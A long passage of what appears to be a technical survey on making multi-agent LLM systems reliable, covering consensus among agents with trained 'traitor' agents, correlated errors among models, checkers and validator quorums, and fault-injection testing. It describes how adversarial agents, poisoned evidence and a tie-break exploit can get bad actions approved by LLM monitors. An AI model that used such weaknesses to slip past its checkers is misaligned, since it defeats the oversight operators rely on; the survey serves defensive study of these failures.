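The protocol's guarantees depend on how densely the agents are connected. For any two groups with no agents in common, at least one group must contain an agent with at least F+1 neighbours outside that group. If this holds, every agent has at least one answer left after filtering, and every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The filtering also cannot split the network into isolated parts, because at least one agent's information can still reach all the others.

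These guarantees apply to scores and connections, and do not ensure that the agents agree or that the answer is right. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent that gives low scores to correct answers will discard them and keep its mistake. Because they guarantee less than classical agreement does, they can allow for three unreliable agents in a group of seven, where classical agreement tolerates only two.

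In the test with 100 maths problems, the strong agents fell only from 81% to 78%. On a set of 500 problems with small Qwen models, the strong agents improved from 68% to 72% and the weak agents from 42% to 55%.

Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable model in any of these experiments with traitors. Four such agents faced three traitors on problems from a 2025 maths competition. The four solved every problem before exchanging messages, and their accuracy was 93% after six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus. Under Zheng and colleagues' protocol it was 10%, because that protocol makes even a capable agent replace its own answer, however good, with that of a more confident neighbour. Even Self-Anchored Consensus left the agents slightly less accurate than they were alone, so consulting other agents makes sense only when they may know something useful.

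The traitors in this study were again easy to resist, because they sent stored answers to unrelated questions, which a capable model can reject by solving the problem itself. A wrong answer with a plausible argument is harder to reject. Ju and colleagues adapted Self-Anchored Consensus to debates over multiple-choice questions, with one trained traitor among four agents. Even with this defence, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 68% to 37%, not much better than the 25% without it. Training the honest agents further to keep their original answers under this kind of pressure held accuracy at 69%. Ju and colleagues did not then retrain the traitor against these agents, so accuracy may be lower against a traitor that has adapted to them.

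### Newer models and richer tasks

The poor results without traitors partly reflect the small models involved, so Berdoz and colleagues' 41.6% does not apply to language models in general. In *AgentsNet* (2025), a benchmark of coordination problems for networks of agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored a perfect 1.00 on reaching consensus, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.69.

Even recent models have difficulty again on harder tasks. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families without traitors. Four agents planned how many workers a business would need in three roles, and each held one private fact about the coming week. A run succeeded if, for every role, the median of the agents' plans was within one worker of the right answer and their plans were within one worker of each other. When the agents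 shared explanations along with their numbers, 220 of 240 runs succeeded, compared with 8 when they shared only numbers.

In a second task, six agents also had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. Only 92 of 240 runs succeeded, even with explanations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all 40 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5. Gao never asked the agents to agree, which may explain some of the disagreement. In 72 runs the median was accurate although the agents' plans differed, so a harness that calculated the median would have had a good answer.

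Gao's first task also shows a limit of trimming. For some roles, every private fact pushed the required number of workers in the same direction, so the right answer lay outside the range of all the starting estimates. The classical validity rule, which keeps the result within the range of the honest starting values, would have excluded that answer. The rule suits sensors that all measure the same temperature, but not agents that each hold different information.

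Language-model agents need to explain themselves, but explanations also give a traitor another way to disrupt agreement. In Ju and colleagues' number game, a traitor trained only to choose positions cut agreement to 23%, and one also trained to write the accompanying messages cut it to 14%.

On richer tasks, agents may also agree too readily. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 2,677 records of agent runs in which the group's decision process was flawed. In 1,913 of them, the agents converged too early or followed the majority without checking the answer. A test that measures only how often agents agree would count many of these as successes.

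Agents that reach agreement may also lose it. In a classical protocol, a value that a majority has accepted stays accepted. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) notes that language-model agents often revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning, even after a majority has formed. These revisions can correct mistakes or introduce them. In Gao's harder task, 193 runs with explanations reached an accurate median at some point, and 37 of those later lost it at least once.

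### Putting the protocol into code

Anand and Pappas's agents improved most when code took over a step that the models had been performing badly. This kind of deterministic wrapper, ordinary software that runs the protocol around the models, is the part of Byzantine fault tolerance that carries over to agents. If the code also calculates each new value, the theorems apply, subject to their usual conditions on the number of traitors and message delivery. The theorems do not apply to agents that have only been given a description of the protocol in a prompt, and the experiments give little reason to trust such agents to carry it out.

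In the shop, four planners could each output an order number, an amount and a destination account. The harness would pass on a refund only if at least three outputs matched, and send everything else to a member of staff. A planner could still argue for a bad refund, but it could not miscount the votes or change its vote after the decision. Matching outputs would not show that the refund was sensible. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a well-formed command to delete the only usable backup, which a consensus protocol will carry out on every replica.

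Agreement protocols are much harder to apply to free text. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) built a protocol for committees of agents that judge a claim and explain their reasons, with each decision requiring signatures from 2f+1 members. The protocol could certify the verdict, but filtering the explanations by meaning failed because honest explanations differed from each other more than the attacks differed from them. A stricter output format reduced the variation among honest explanations twentyfold, and the attacks then stood out. This result is a good reason to have agents fill in fields wherever the task allows it.

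The wrapper is also a component that can fail. Xu and colleagues found that two traitors could exploit the tie-break rule in their own protocol. Suppose eight honest agents vote five to three that the evidence for a claim is insufficient. The traitors join the minority, which makes the vote five to five, and the published rule resolves the tie in favour of the claim. The protocol then issues a valid certificate for a verdict that most of the honest agents rejected. The repair took four lines of code. Exhaustive testing can also find flaws of this sort, because ten voters choosing among three verdicts can vote in only 59,049 ways, and a tester can run every combination through the counting code.

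## Redundancy and the assumption that failures are independent

Moving a vote into ordinary code makes the count reliable, but the vote still cannot reveal a mistake that all the planners share.

Redundancy means adding components that do the same job, so that the system survives when one of them fails. It works well for hardware that wears out, because three power supplies seldom wear out at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that software does not automatically get the same benefit. Programs fail because of design mistakes, and separately written programs may contain the same mistakes.

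### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose the shop asks three planners whether a refund is due, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases, and all three in 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases.

Now suppose that 3% of requests contain a phrase that misleads all three planners. On the other 97%, each planner errs independently 7.2% of the time, so its overall error rate is still 10%. The majority is now wrong on 4.4% of requests, the 3% with the misleading phrase plus 1.4% on which at least two planners err by chance. Testing each planner alone would not reveal the difference, because each errs 10% of the time either way.

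| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 3% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.02% |

Adding more voters can't bring the second figure below 3%. Requiring a unanimous vote doesn't help either, because all three planners still agree on the wrong answer in just over 3% of cases. The same limit applies to a system that votes after every step of a long task.

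*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general version of this limit. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. A shared influence that makes every voter less accurate, but still right more often than not, only slows the fall in the error rate.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is an attempt to make redundant programs fail independently. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a voter compares the outputs. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed.

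Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

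The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. For instance, some students checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all occurred in programs from both universities, so having the same teacher could not explain them.

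Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study. Knight and Leveson had anticipated several objections, such as the use of students and the small size of the program. They pointed out that the student with the most experience of real-time programming had also made several of the shared mistakes. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they complained that critics had misdescribed their work, which tested only whether versions fail independently. The original paper concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, and explicitly did not conclude that it never works.

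*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and supports both parts of that conclusion. Working from the original specification, the agents produced 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even across different agents and programming languages.

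Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very faulty program accounted for more than half of the 387, and much of the gain came from outvoting it. Many groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, the most for any group, which suggests that the shared mistake affected all of them. Voting is therefore much better at removing faults peculiar to one program than faults that several programs share.

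### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this with a model in which some inputs are more likely than others to make any given program fail.

For each input x, let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate of a typical program. Two separately written programs both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so the rate at which they fail together is the average of θ². This equals the square of the average plus the variance of θ:

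E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint failure rate if failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than the product of the separate rates.

Suppose 90% of refund requests are easy, and a planner gets 5% of those wrong. The other 10% are hard, and it gets 55% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 10%. If planners' errors were independent across all requests, two planners would both be wrong on 1% of requests, and a majority of three would be wrong on 2.8%. If their errors are independent only within each group, these rates rise to 3.25% and 6.4%.

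Adding many more planners would eventually bring the error rate back up to 10%, because they would settle almost every easy request correctly and almost every hard one incorrectly. With about a thousand planners, the shop would do hardly any better than with one. Eckhardt and Lee therefore derived a condition for when several versions are better than one, instead of assuming that they always are.

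### Correlated errors in language models

Language models have more in common than the students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

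Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing the planners with better ones may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the proportion that the planners share.

The random baseline is somewhat unfair, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. This matters little for a vote, because a shared wrong answer can win regardless of why the models chose it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

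A common measure of the loss is the number of effective votes, which is the number of independent voters whose average would vary by the same amount. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this number is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). It falls from k when ρ is 0 to 1 when ρ is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, rather than the 99.99% expected under independence.

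That study counted a judgment as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, and some items are ambiguous enough that the models may have shared a defensible reading. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes when the judges compared pairs of answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an even stronger effect for rough numerical estimates. The errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. The paper notes that shared knowledge, the choice of questions and mistakes in the answer key could all produce this correlation.

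The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. In 17 of 330 cases (5.2%), all 67 missed the same problem, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such cases, there is considerable uncertainty about the size of the gap, and Chen estimates that the rate was between 1.7 and 3.4 times the prediction. Regardless of that uncertainty, no method that picks one of the models' answers could have scored more than 94.8% on these problems.

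### Validators that follow the rules and are wrong together

Byzantine fault tolerance allows f components to behave arbitrarily and assumes the rest are correct. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers language-model validators that follow the protocol but still approve a bad action. In its example, an operator asks to give a cloud account permission to change a live system. The validators all read the same evidence and approve the request with properly signed votes. Granting it breaks a security boundary, but the protocol's records show no fault.

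He and Yu prove that extra copies cannot remove this risk. If a hidden cause makes every copy of a model approve a bad action, and those copies have enough votes to pass it, the chance of a bad approval is at least the chance that the cause occurs. They also prove that counting votes cannot guarantee a correct decision without another assumption or check, because the same set of votes could accompany a good action or a bad one.

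They then adapt the usual voting thresholds. Suppose there are N validators, of which f may be Byzantine. Let e be the most honest validators that might approve the same bad action, and u the most that might fail to approve a good one. The number of approvals required, q, has to satisfy three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that a bad action cannot pass.
- q > (N + f)/2, so that two conflicting actions cannot both pass.
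- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good action can pass.

He and Yu illustrate this with invented figures for seven validators, one of which may be Byzantine. If the validators are copies of one model, with e = 5 and u = 2, the first condition requires seven approvals and the third allows at most four, so no threshold works. If the group is more varied, with e = 2 and u = 1, a threshold of five satisfies all three conditions. Treating the two mistaken validators as Byzantine too would require ten validators instead of seven.

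Finding e is the hard part. It is an upper limit on mistaken approvals that holds at a chosen confidence level, so an average error rate is not enough to set it. He and Yu describe how to estimate e but have not done so for real validators.

### A checker that shares the planner's model

Similar arithmetic applies to the refund agent, which has one planner and one checker. If the planner writes a bad plan in 10% of cases and the checker misses 10% of bad plans, the shop might expect 1% of all refunds to be wrong. That estimate holds only if the checker misses 10% of this planner's bad plans. If both use the same model and the checker misses half of them, 5% of refunds will be wrong.

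*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this effect on questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written each one. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after the study adjusted for how lenient each model was and how hard each error was to spot. Starting the checker in a fresh conversation and hiding the author's identity, as this study did, is therefore not enough to make it independent.

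*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found the same tendency within model families. Checkers from other families improved results most, but the benefit shrank as a checker's own solutions became more similar to the ones it checked. A checker's general accuracy did not reliably predict how much it would help a particular model.

A same-model checker can still be useful if it does something the planner did not. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several options, such as comparing multiple attempts, concentrating on one claim at a time, or looking up a source the planner had not consulted. In the shop, a checker that rereads the plan to judge whether it looks right is likely to repeat the planner's mistake, but one that has to fetch the card charge and compare the two amounts may catch it. *VeriHarness* acknowledges that shared blind spots remain when the relevant claim goes unexamined or the evidence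 cannot settle it.

### Testing for independence

Knight and Leveson's method works for agents with few changes:

1. Collect inputs with known right answers and run every component on all of them, without letting any component see another's output.
2. Record which components fail on each input, and what wrong answers they give.
3. Multiply the separate failure rates to get the joint rate that independence predicts, and compare it with the observed rate.
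4. Repeat the comparison on attacked inputs.

Suppose two checkers judge the same 10,000 plans, and one is wrong on 200 and the other on 300. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6 plans (0.02 × 0.03 × 10,000). If both are wrong on 60, the second checker gives far less protection than its 3% error rate suggests. To test whether a planner and its checker fail independently, the tester can give the checker bad plans from that planner and from other models, and compare how often it accepts each.

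The tester also has to count failures of the whole group, because the failure rates of pairs do not determine them. Suppose three checkers are each wrong on 10% of plans, and each pair is wrong together on 3%. The majority is wrong on 3% of plans if all three fail on the same 3%, but on 9% if each pair fails together on a different 3%.

Joint failures affect the shop in the same way whether they come from hard inputs or from shared training, but the cause matters to anyone trying to reduce them. Kohli compared the judges with simulated independent judges on equally difficult items and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much humans disagreed, and an item that is easy for people may be hard for every model, so this result doesn't rule out Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

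Failure rates under attack need a separate calculation because an attacker can choose inputs that make components fail together. Two checkers might make unrelated mistakes on ordinary requests but both obey the same hidden instruction. He and Yu recommend testing with poisoned evidence that all the validators read, corrupted search results, ambiguous policies and traps aimed at one model family. They also recommend repeating the tests whenever a model, tool or document collection changes, and otherwise about every 30 days.

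Such tests can reveal dependence much more easily than they can establish independence. If two checkers each fail on 1% of plans and their failures are independent, both should fail on about one plan in 10,000. Even if a test of 10,000 plans found no joint failures, the true rate could still be about three in 10,000. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. An engineer who multiplies failure probabilities in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, needs other grounds for treating the failures as independent.

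### Making failures less alike

The easiest remedy for shared mistakes is to give copies of one model different instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this in a mathematics competition, with some copies instructed to begin with small cases and others to work backwards, but the different instructions did not solve the problem.

Using different model families is more promising, but the family label alone is a poor guide to which models will make different errors. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* could not show that models from the same family had more similar errors than models from different families. It is better to choose models by their measured diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen this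 way with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, although most of the reductions were small. On WorldSense, a test of spatial and logical consistency, wrong answers fell from 4.6 to 3.2 per 100. On the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, they fell by 4.3 per 100, but the groups left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer. That would be a good exchange for the shop if a member of staff can take the undecided cases.

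Giving the components different information can help more, because even unrelated models will agree on a false price if they read it from the same database. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that requiring approvals based on at least two separate records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% for the same protection against fraud. The shop could have one checker read the order record and another read the card company's record, and require both to approve.

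The third remedy is a check that does not use a model, such as code that compares the refund with the original card charge. Such a check will also miss some errors, since it can't determine whether a photograph shows a broken kettle, but it is unlikely to fail on the same requests as the planner. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, requests that are hard for one are often easy for the other, so the check and the planner should fail together less often than two models do.

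Ordinary code can still share a cause of failure with the models, such as a faulty database that both read. It may also contain the same misunderstanding of the rules. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared failures they found to an ambiguous passage in the specification. If the shop's policy allows refunds "within thirty days" without saying whether the period starts at purchase or delivery, the programmer and the planner may both choose the wrong start date.

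## Fault injection: breaking tools and model calls on purpose

Fault injection means breaking a component on purpose, under controlled conditions, to see how the rest of the system responds. For example, the shop could set up a copy of its system that moves no real money, make the customer database return €600 for a €60 kettle, and see what the refund agent does, rather than waiting for that error to occur.

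Fault injection comes from dependability testing. Engineers have long introduced faults into hardware, operating systems and the interfaces between programs, as the researchers did when they bombarded a communication chip with heavy ions. Netflix later applied the method to its live systems with the Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures to check that the service kept running. The best known of these programs, Chaos Monkey, shut down servers at random. This practice became known as chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) adapted it to language-model agents.

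Shutting down a server causes a crash, the mildest type of failure. Iannillo and colleagues point out that chaos engineering on servers and networks works below the level at which an agent interprets what its tools return. To test whether the planner would notice a wrong price, a tester has to change the price in a reply that otherwise looks normal.

### The steps of an injection test

A test of the refund agent might go as follows:

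1. Choose the boundary where the fault will enter, such as the connection between the planner and the customer database.
2. Define the faults, for example an error message, a delay of 30 seconds or a price with the decimal point in the wrong place.
3. Set how long each fault lasts. A transient fault affects a single call, an intermittent fault comes and goes, and a permanent fault affects every call until someone repairs the cause.
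4. Run the same refund requests with and without the fault, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
5. Check that the fault occurred and reached the planner.
6. Score the outcome (whether the customer received €60), the recovery (whether the agent found another way or reported the problem) and the damage (whether any money went astray).

The injector usually sits between two components. MCP-Injector, which Iannillo and colleagues built, acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the real server. It can forward a request and change the reply, or return an error without contacting the server. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* documents a similar tool for the connection between an agent and its language model. Testers can corrupt messages between agents in the same way.

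Matched runs matter because language models vary between runs, so a single bad run with a fault may be bad by chance. *AgentCheck* removes some of this variation by recording every tool reply in a clean run, then replaying them with one changed. If the agent then makes a call that has no recorded reply, the real tool answers it. The developer can then add a fix and rerun the agent against the same fault. Because the clean run makes real tool calls, this procedure is safe only with read-only tools or isolated copies of other tools.

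The fifth step is easy to skip, but an injection can fail without anyone noticing. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs in which Iannillo and colleagues meant to inject one. In 29 of these runs the agent never called a tool, and in the other 26 the injector had selected an intermittent fault that never appeared. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared every faulty run with a clean run of the same task and checked for the trace the fault should have left. For instance, a fault meant to trap an agent in a loop had to produce at least three identical tool calls.

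Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, set aside 500 trials on each of two computers as unknown because no record confirmed that the injector had lost or delayed the reply as planned. Counting these trials as successes would have credited the system with surviving faults that may never have happened. Xu then ran new trials in which the injector issued a receipt for each fault.

Testers need to run each condition more than once to score an agent. Gupta's measure, R(k, ε, λ), is the average chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task when the tester rewords the request to a degree ε and makes tools fail with intensity λ. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it would succeed in both of two runs 81% of the time and in all of eight runs 43% of the time. Gupta judges success by the final state of a simulated database, for example whether it shows a confirmed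 flight booking in the right name, so an agent gets no credit for just saying it made the booking.

### MCP-Injector and permanent faults

Iannillo and colleagues wanted their mix of injected faults to resemble the problems people report, so they used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussion threads from public MCP projects by type of failure and how long it lasted. This produced 13,824 usable failures, and the injector draws faults in the same proportions. About 91% of the failures were permanent, 8% were intermittent and less than 1% were transient. People are more likely to report a tool that stays broken than one that fails once and recovers, so live systems probably have a larger share of temporary faults. For this reason, they describe their mix as a stress test.

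The injector can produce six faults. It can alter a few characters in a reply, replace about a third of the words, return the wrong type of data, return an error message, wait 30 seconds before replying, or never reply.

The experiment used 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Each combination of task, framework and model ran three times without the injector, three times with an injector that changed nothing, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. GPT-4o mini graded the answers. Runs with the inactive injector scored about the same as those without one, so the injector itself was not lowering the scores.

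Injecting faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 93% of the runs with faults, but even among tasks they finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%. An operator who monitored only whether the agent finished its tasks would have missed most of the harm.

The larger model was no more tolerant of faults. It kept about the same share of its normal score as the smaller model. It finished 91% of its runs and the smaller model finished 96%, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error is wide enough that size could still help modestly. The two models also scored about the same without faults, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much more capable model would tolerate faults better.

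The framework may matter more than the model. Agents built with LangChain lost the least performance, but the evidence is weak, partly because agents in another framework made more tool calls and so encountered almost four times as many faults per run.

Agents seldom worked out what kind of fault they faced. In the written reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, agents typically guessed that they had used the wrong parameters, and never distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one. One agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row, but agents more often switched to another tool.

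Switching could not help much, because in most runs the injector chose one permanent fault at the first tool call and applied it to every tool. If every tool returns an error, no agent can complete a task that needs live data, and the best response is to say so. One agent told the user that it could not reach the map search and offered to try another approach, but it scored 0. Another agent answered a unit-conversion task from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.3 for task completion.

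These scores would be the wrong way round for the shop. A planner that cannot read an order should report the problem, and one that fills in the price from memory is dangerous even if the price is right. The fall to 3.23 therefore shows how much the agents depended on working tools, but it is weaker evidence of how sensibly they behaved without them.

### The Princeton reliability metrics

A test at Princeton University gave a far more favourable result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA contains research tasks that require browsing the web and using files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers defined twelve metrics in four groups.

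| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher on tasks it gets right, plus a score that combines the two |
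| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare but catastrophic action. On the customer-service tasks, the most common violations involved incorrect charges and refunds.

The metric for fault robustness is the agent's accuracy with faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 76% with faults scores 0.95. The ratio separates robustness from ability, so a weak agent can score 1 if faults make it no worse.

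The injector had a 20% chance of starting a fault on each tool call, and most models still scored close to 1. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the tracker, 12 of 15 agents score at least 0.95, and the lowest score is 0.81. Scores varied more between models when the user's request was reworded than when their tools were broken.

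The tracker also corrects a mistake in the preprint's metric for consistent outcomes, which gave a task zero unless all its runs succeeded or all failed. The new formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs of a task now scores 0.36 on it.

### Why the two results differ

The two tests broke tools in different ways and measured different things.

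| | Iannillo and colleagues | Rabanser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of faults | 91% permanent | A new chance of a fault on each call |
| Type of fault | 71% explicit errors | 90% timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors |
| Models | Two open-weight models | 14 commercial models |
| Score | A model's grade for the answer and its use of tools | Correct answer or final database state, relative to runs without faults |
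| Result | Average score fell by 60% | Most models lost little accuracy |

Duration is probably the most important difference. Retrying can get an agent past a temporary fault, but not past a tool that stays broken. Gupta's results support this explanation. The two models in that study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are older than most of those tested at Princeton, yet agents with a simple loop of reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, most of which a retry could fix. Agents that also reflected on their failures recovered from 35 of 52, though this gap could be due to chance.

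AgentChaos varied how long faults lasted, injecting them once, on the first three calls, on 30% of calls or on every call. When every call had a fault, performance collapsed even in the systems that normally coped best.

The Princeton agents may also have met fewer faults than the 20% figure suggests. In the published pseudocode, the injector itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before passing the fault to the agent. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then reach the agent as faults. An agent making ten tool calls would have about an 81% chance of meeting no fault, compared with 11% if every fault got through. The accompanying text describes these retries as the agent's own, and the code that ran may differ from the pseudocode. If the pseudocode is accurate, the scores mainly reflect the injector's recovery, not the agent's.

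The two sets of faults differ less in type than in duration, but the difference in type still matters. In the MCP-Injector runs, replies with a third of their words replaced made up 29% of the faults that occurred, because agents that received them kept calling tools and received more. At Princeton, truncated, malformed and empty replies together made up only a tenth of the faults. Differences between the models could also explain part of the gap, since gpt-oss-20b is much less capable than the best models tested at Princeton. Nobody has yet run the same agents on the same tasks with both sets of faults, which would show how much each factor contributes.

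Until then, the Princeton figures are the better guide if the shop's payment tool occasionally drops a connection. The shop should expect something closer to the MCP-Injector results if the password that gives the planner access to the customer database expires overnight, and what matters in that case is whether the agent stops and tells someone.

### Silent faults

An agent can retry a call or report a problem only if it notices something is wrong. A silent fault gives it no error signal, and *AgentCheck* shows how much difference this makes. Its library contains 120 test scenarios, ten for each of twelve faults. Four are tool execution faults (a timeout, a server error, denied permission and a renamed field), four are data quality faults (an outdated value, two conflicting values, an answer to a different question and an empty result), and four are attacks.

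The five agent configurations passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 scenarios with tool-execution faults, but only 4.75 out of 10 with data-quality faults. Data quality was the weakest category for all five. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best, with 29 of 40, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst, with 13.

In one scenario, agents had to find the current population of India, and the injector replaced the up-to-date figure with the 2011 census figure. Three agents reported 1.21 billion as the current population. The other two noticed the year in the reply and gave a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion.

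The remedies that work for visible faults do little for less visible ones such as outdated data. In *AgentCheck*, adding automatic retries to the Llama agent raised its score from 3 of 10 timeout scenarios passed to all 10. With outdated data, its score fell from 4 to 3, since asking an outdated source again returns the same value. Better handling of data formats helped with empty results, and a combination of fixes raised that score from 1 to 7. But with the same combination, the agent passed only 6 timeout scenarios, fewer than with retries alone, so a developer who adds a fix for one fault has to retest the others.

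The team invented the data-quality scenarios, and *AgentCheck* treats the weakness they reveal as a hypothesis. But other evidence supports that hypothesis, including the experiment Wang and colleagues cited, in which agents flagged plausible wrong values much less often than explicit errors.

An agent can catch a silent fault only if it has a clue that something is wrong. The census reply contained a year, so a careful reader could catch the problem. A price of €600 for a kettle looks wrong to anyone who knows what kettles cost. But if the database returns €66 instead of €60, nothing in the reply reveals the mistake, and no model can find it by reasoning alone. The shop has to supply another source, such as the original card charge. A tester should therefore record whether each silent fault leaves a clue the agent can reach. Without that record, a low score could mean either that the agent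 was careless or that the task was impossible.

Agents also have to decide when to believe a tool, and benchmarks can reward opposite behaviour. Soni, in *ToolFailBench*, gave 19 models 750 tasks in which a tool's reply contradicted what the model would probably have assumed, and counted ignoring the reply as a failure. That is reasonable when the tool is right, as it usually is with today's share prices. But an agent trained to do well on this test alone might accept the €600 kettle without question. An agent should pass both kinds of test, which requires weighing the tool's reply against other evidence.

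### Truncated replies

Models can also return damaged output. AgentChaos tested five agent systems with four language models, corrupting the models' replies in 65 ways. Cutting replies to 30% of their length reduced success more than server errors or timeouts did. Agents usually notice a server error and try again, but a truncated reply can look complete. For example, if the checker writes "Approve the refund only if the photograph shows the damage," cutting the reply to about 30% of its length leaves "Approve the refund".

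Truncation was also the hardest fault to trace. Attempts to identify the type of fault from an agent's output succeeded in only 4.3% of truncation cases, and developers tended to blame the model's ability instead. A team that made this mistake might pay for a better model without fixing the problem.

How much performance dropped depended on the design of the agent system. On the HumanEval programming problems, MapCoder, which passes work along a fixed sequence of steps, lost 46 to 49 percentage points, averaged over the different faults. Three systems whose agents debate, converse or repeatedly revise their work lost 15 to 24. In AgentChaos's figures, MapCoder came last with all four language models, but the order of the other three systems changed with the model. This contradicts the paper's statement that the ranking was identical for all four models.

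Developers can turn some silent faults into visible ones. If the checker must return its decision in a structured record with a closing marker, a truncated record fails the format check and the harness can ask again. Many model services also report why a reply ended, so ordinary code can reject any reply that was cut off by the length limit. Neither measure catches a complete reply with the wrong content.

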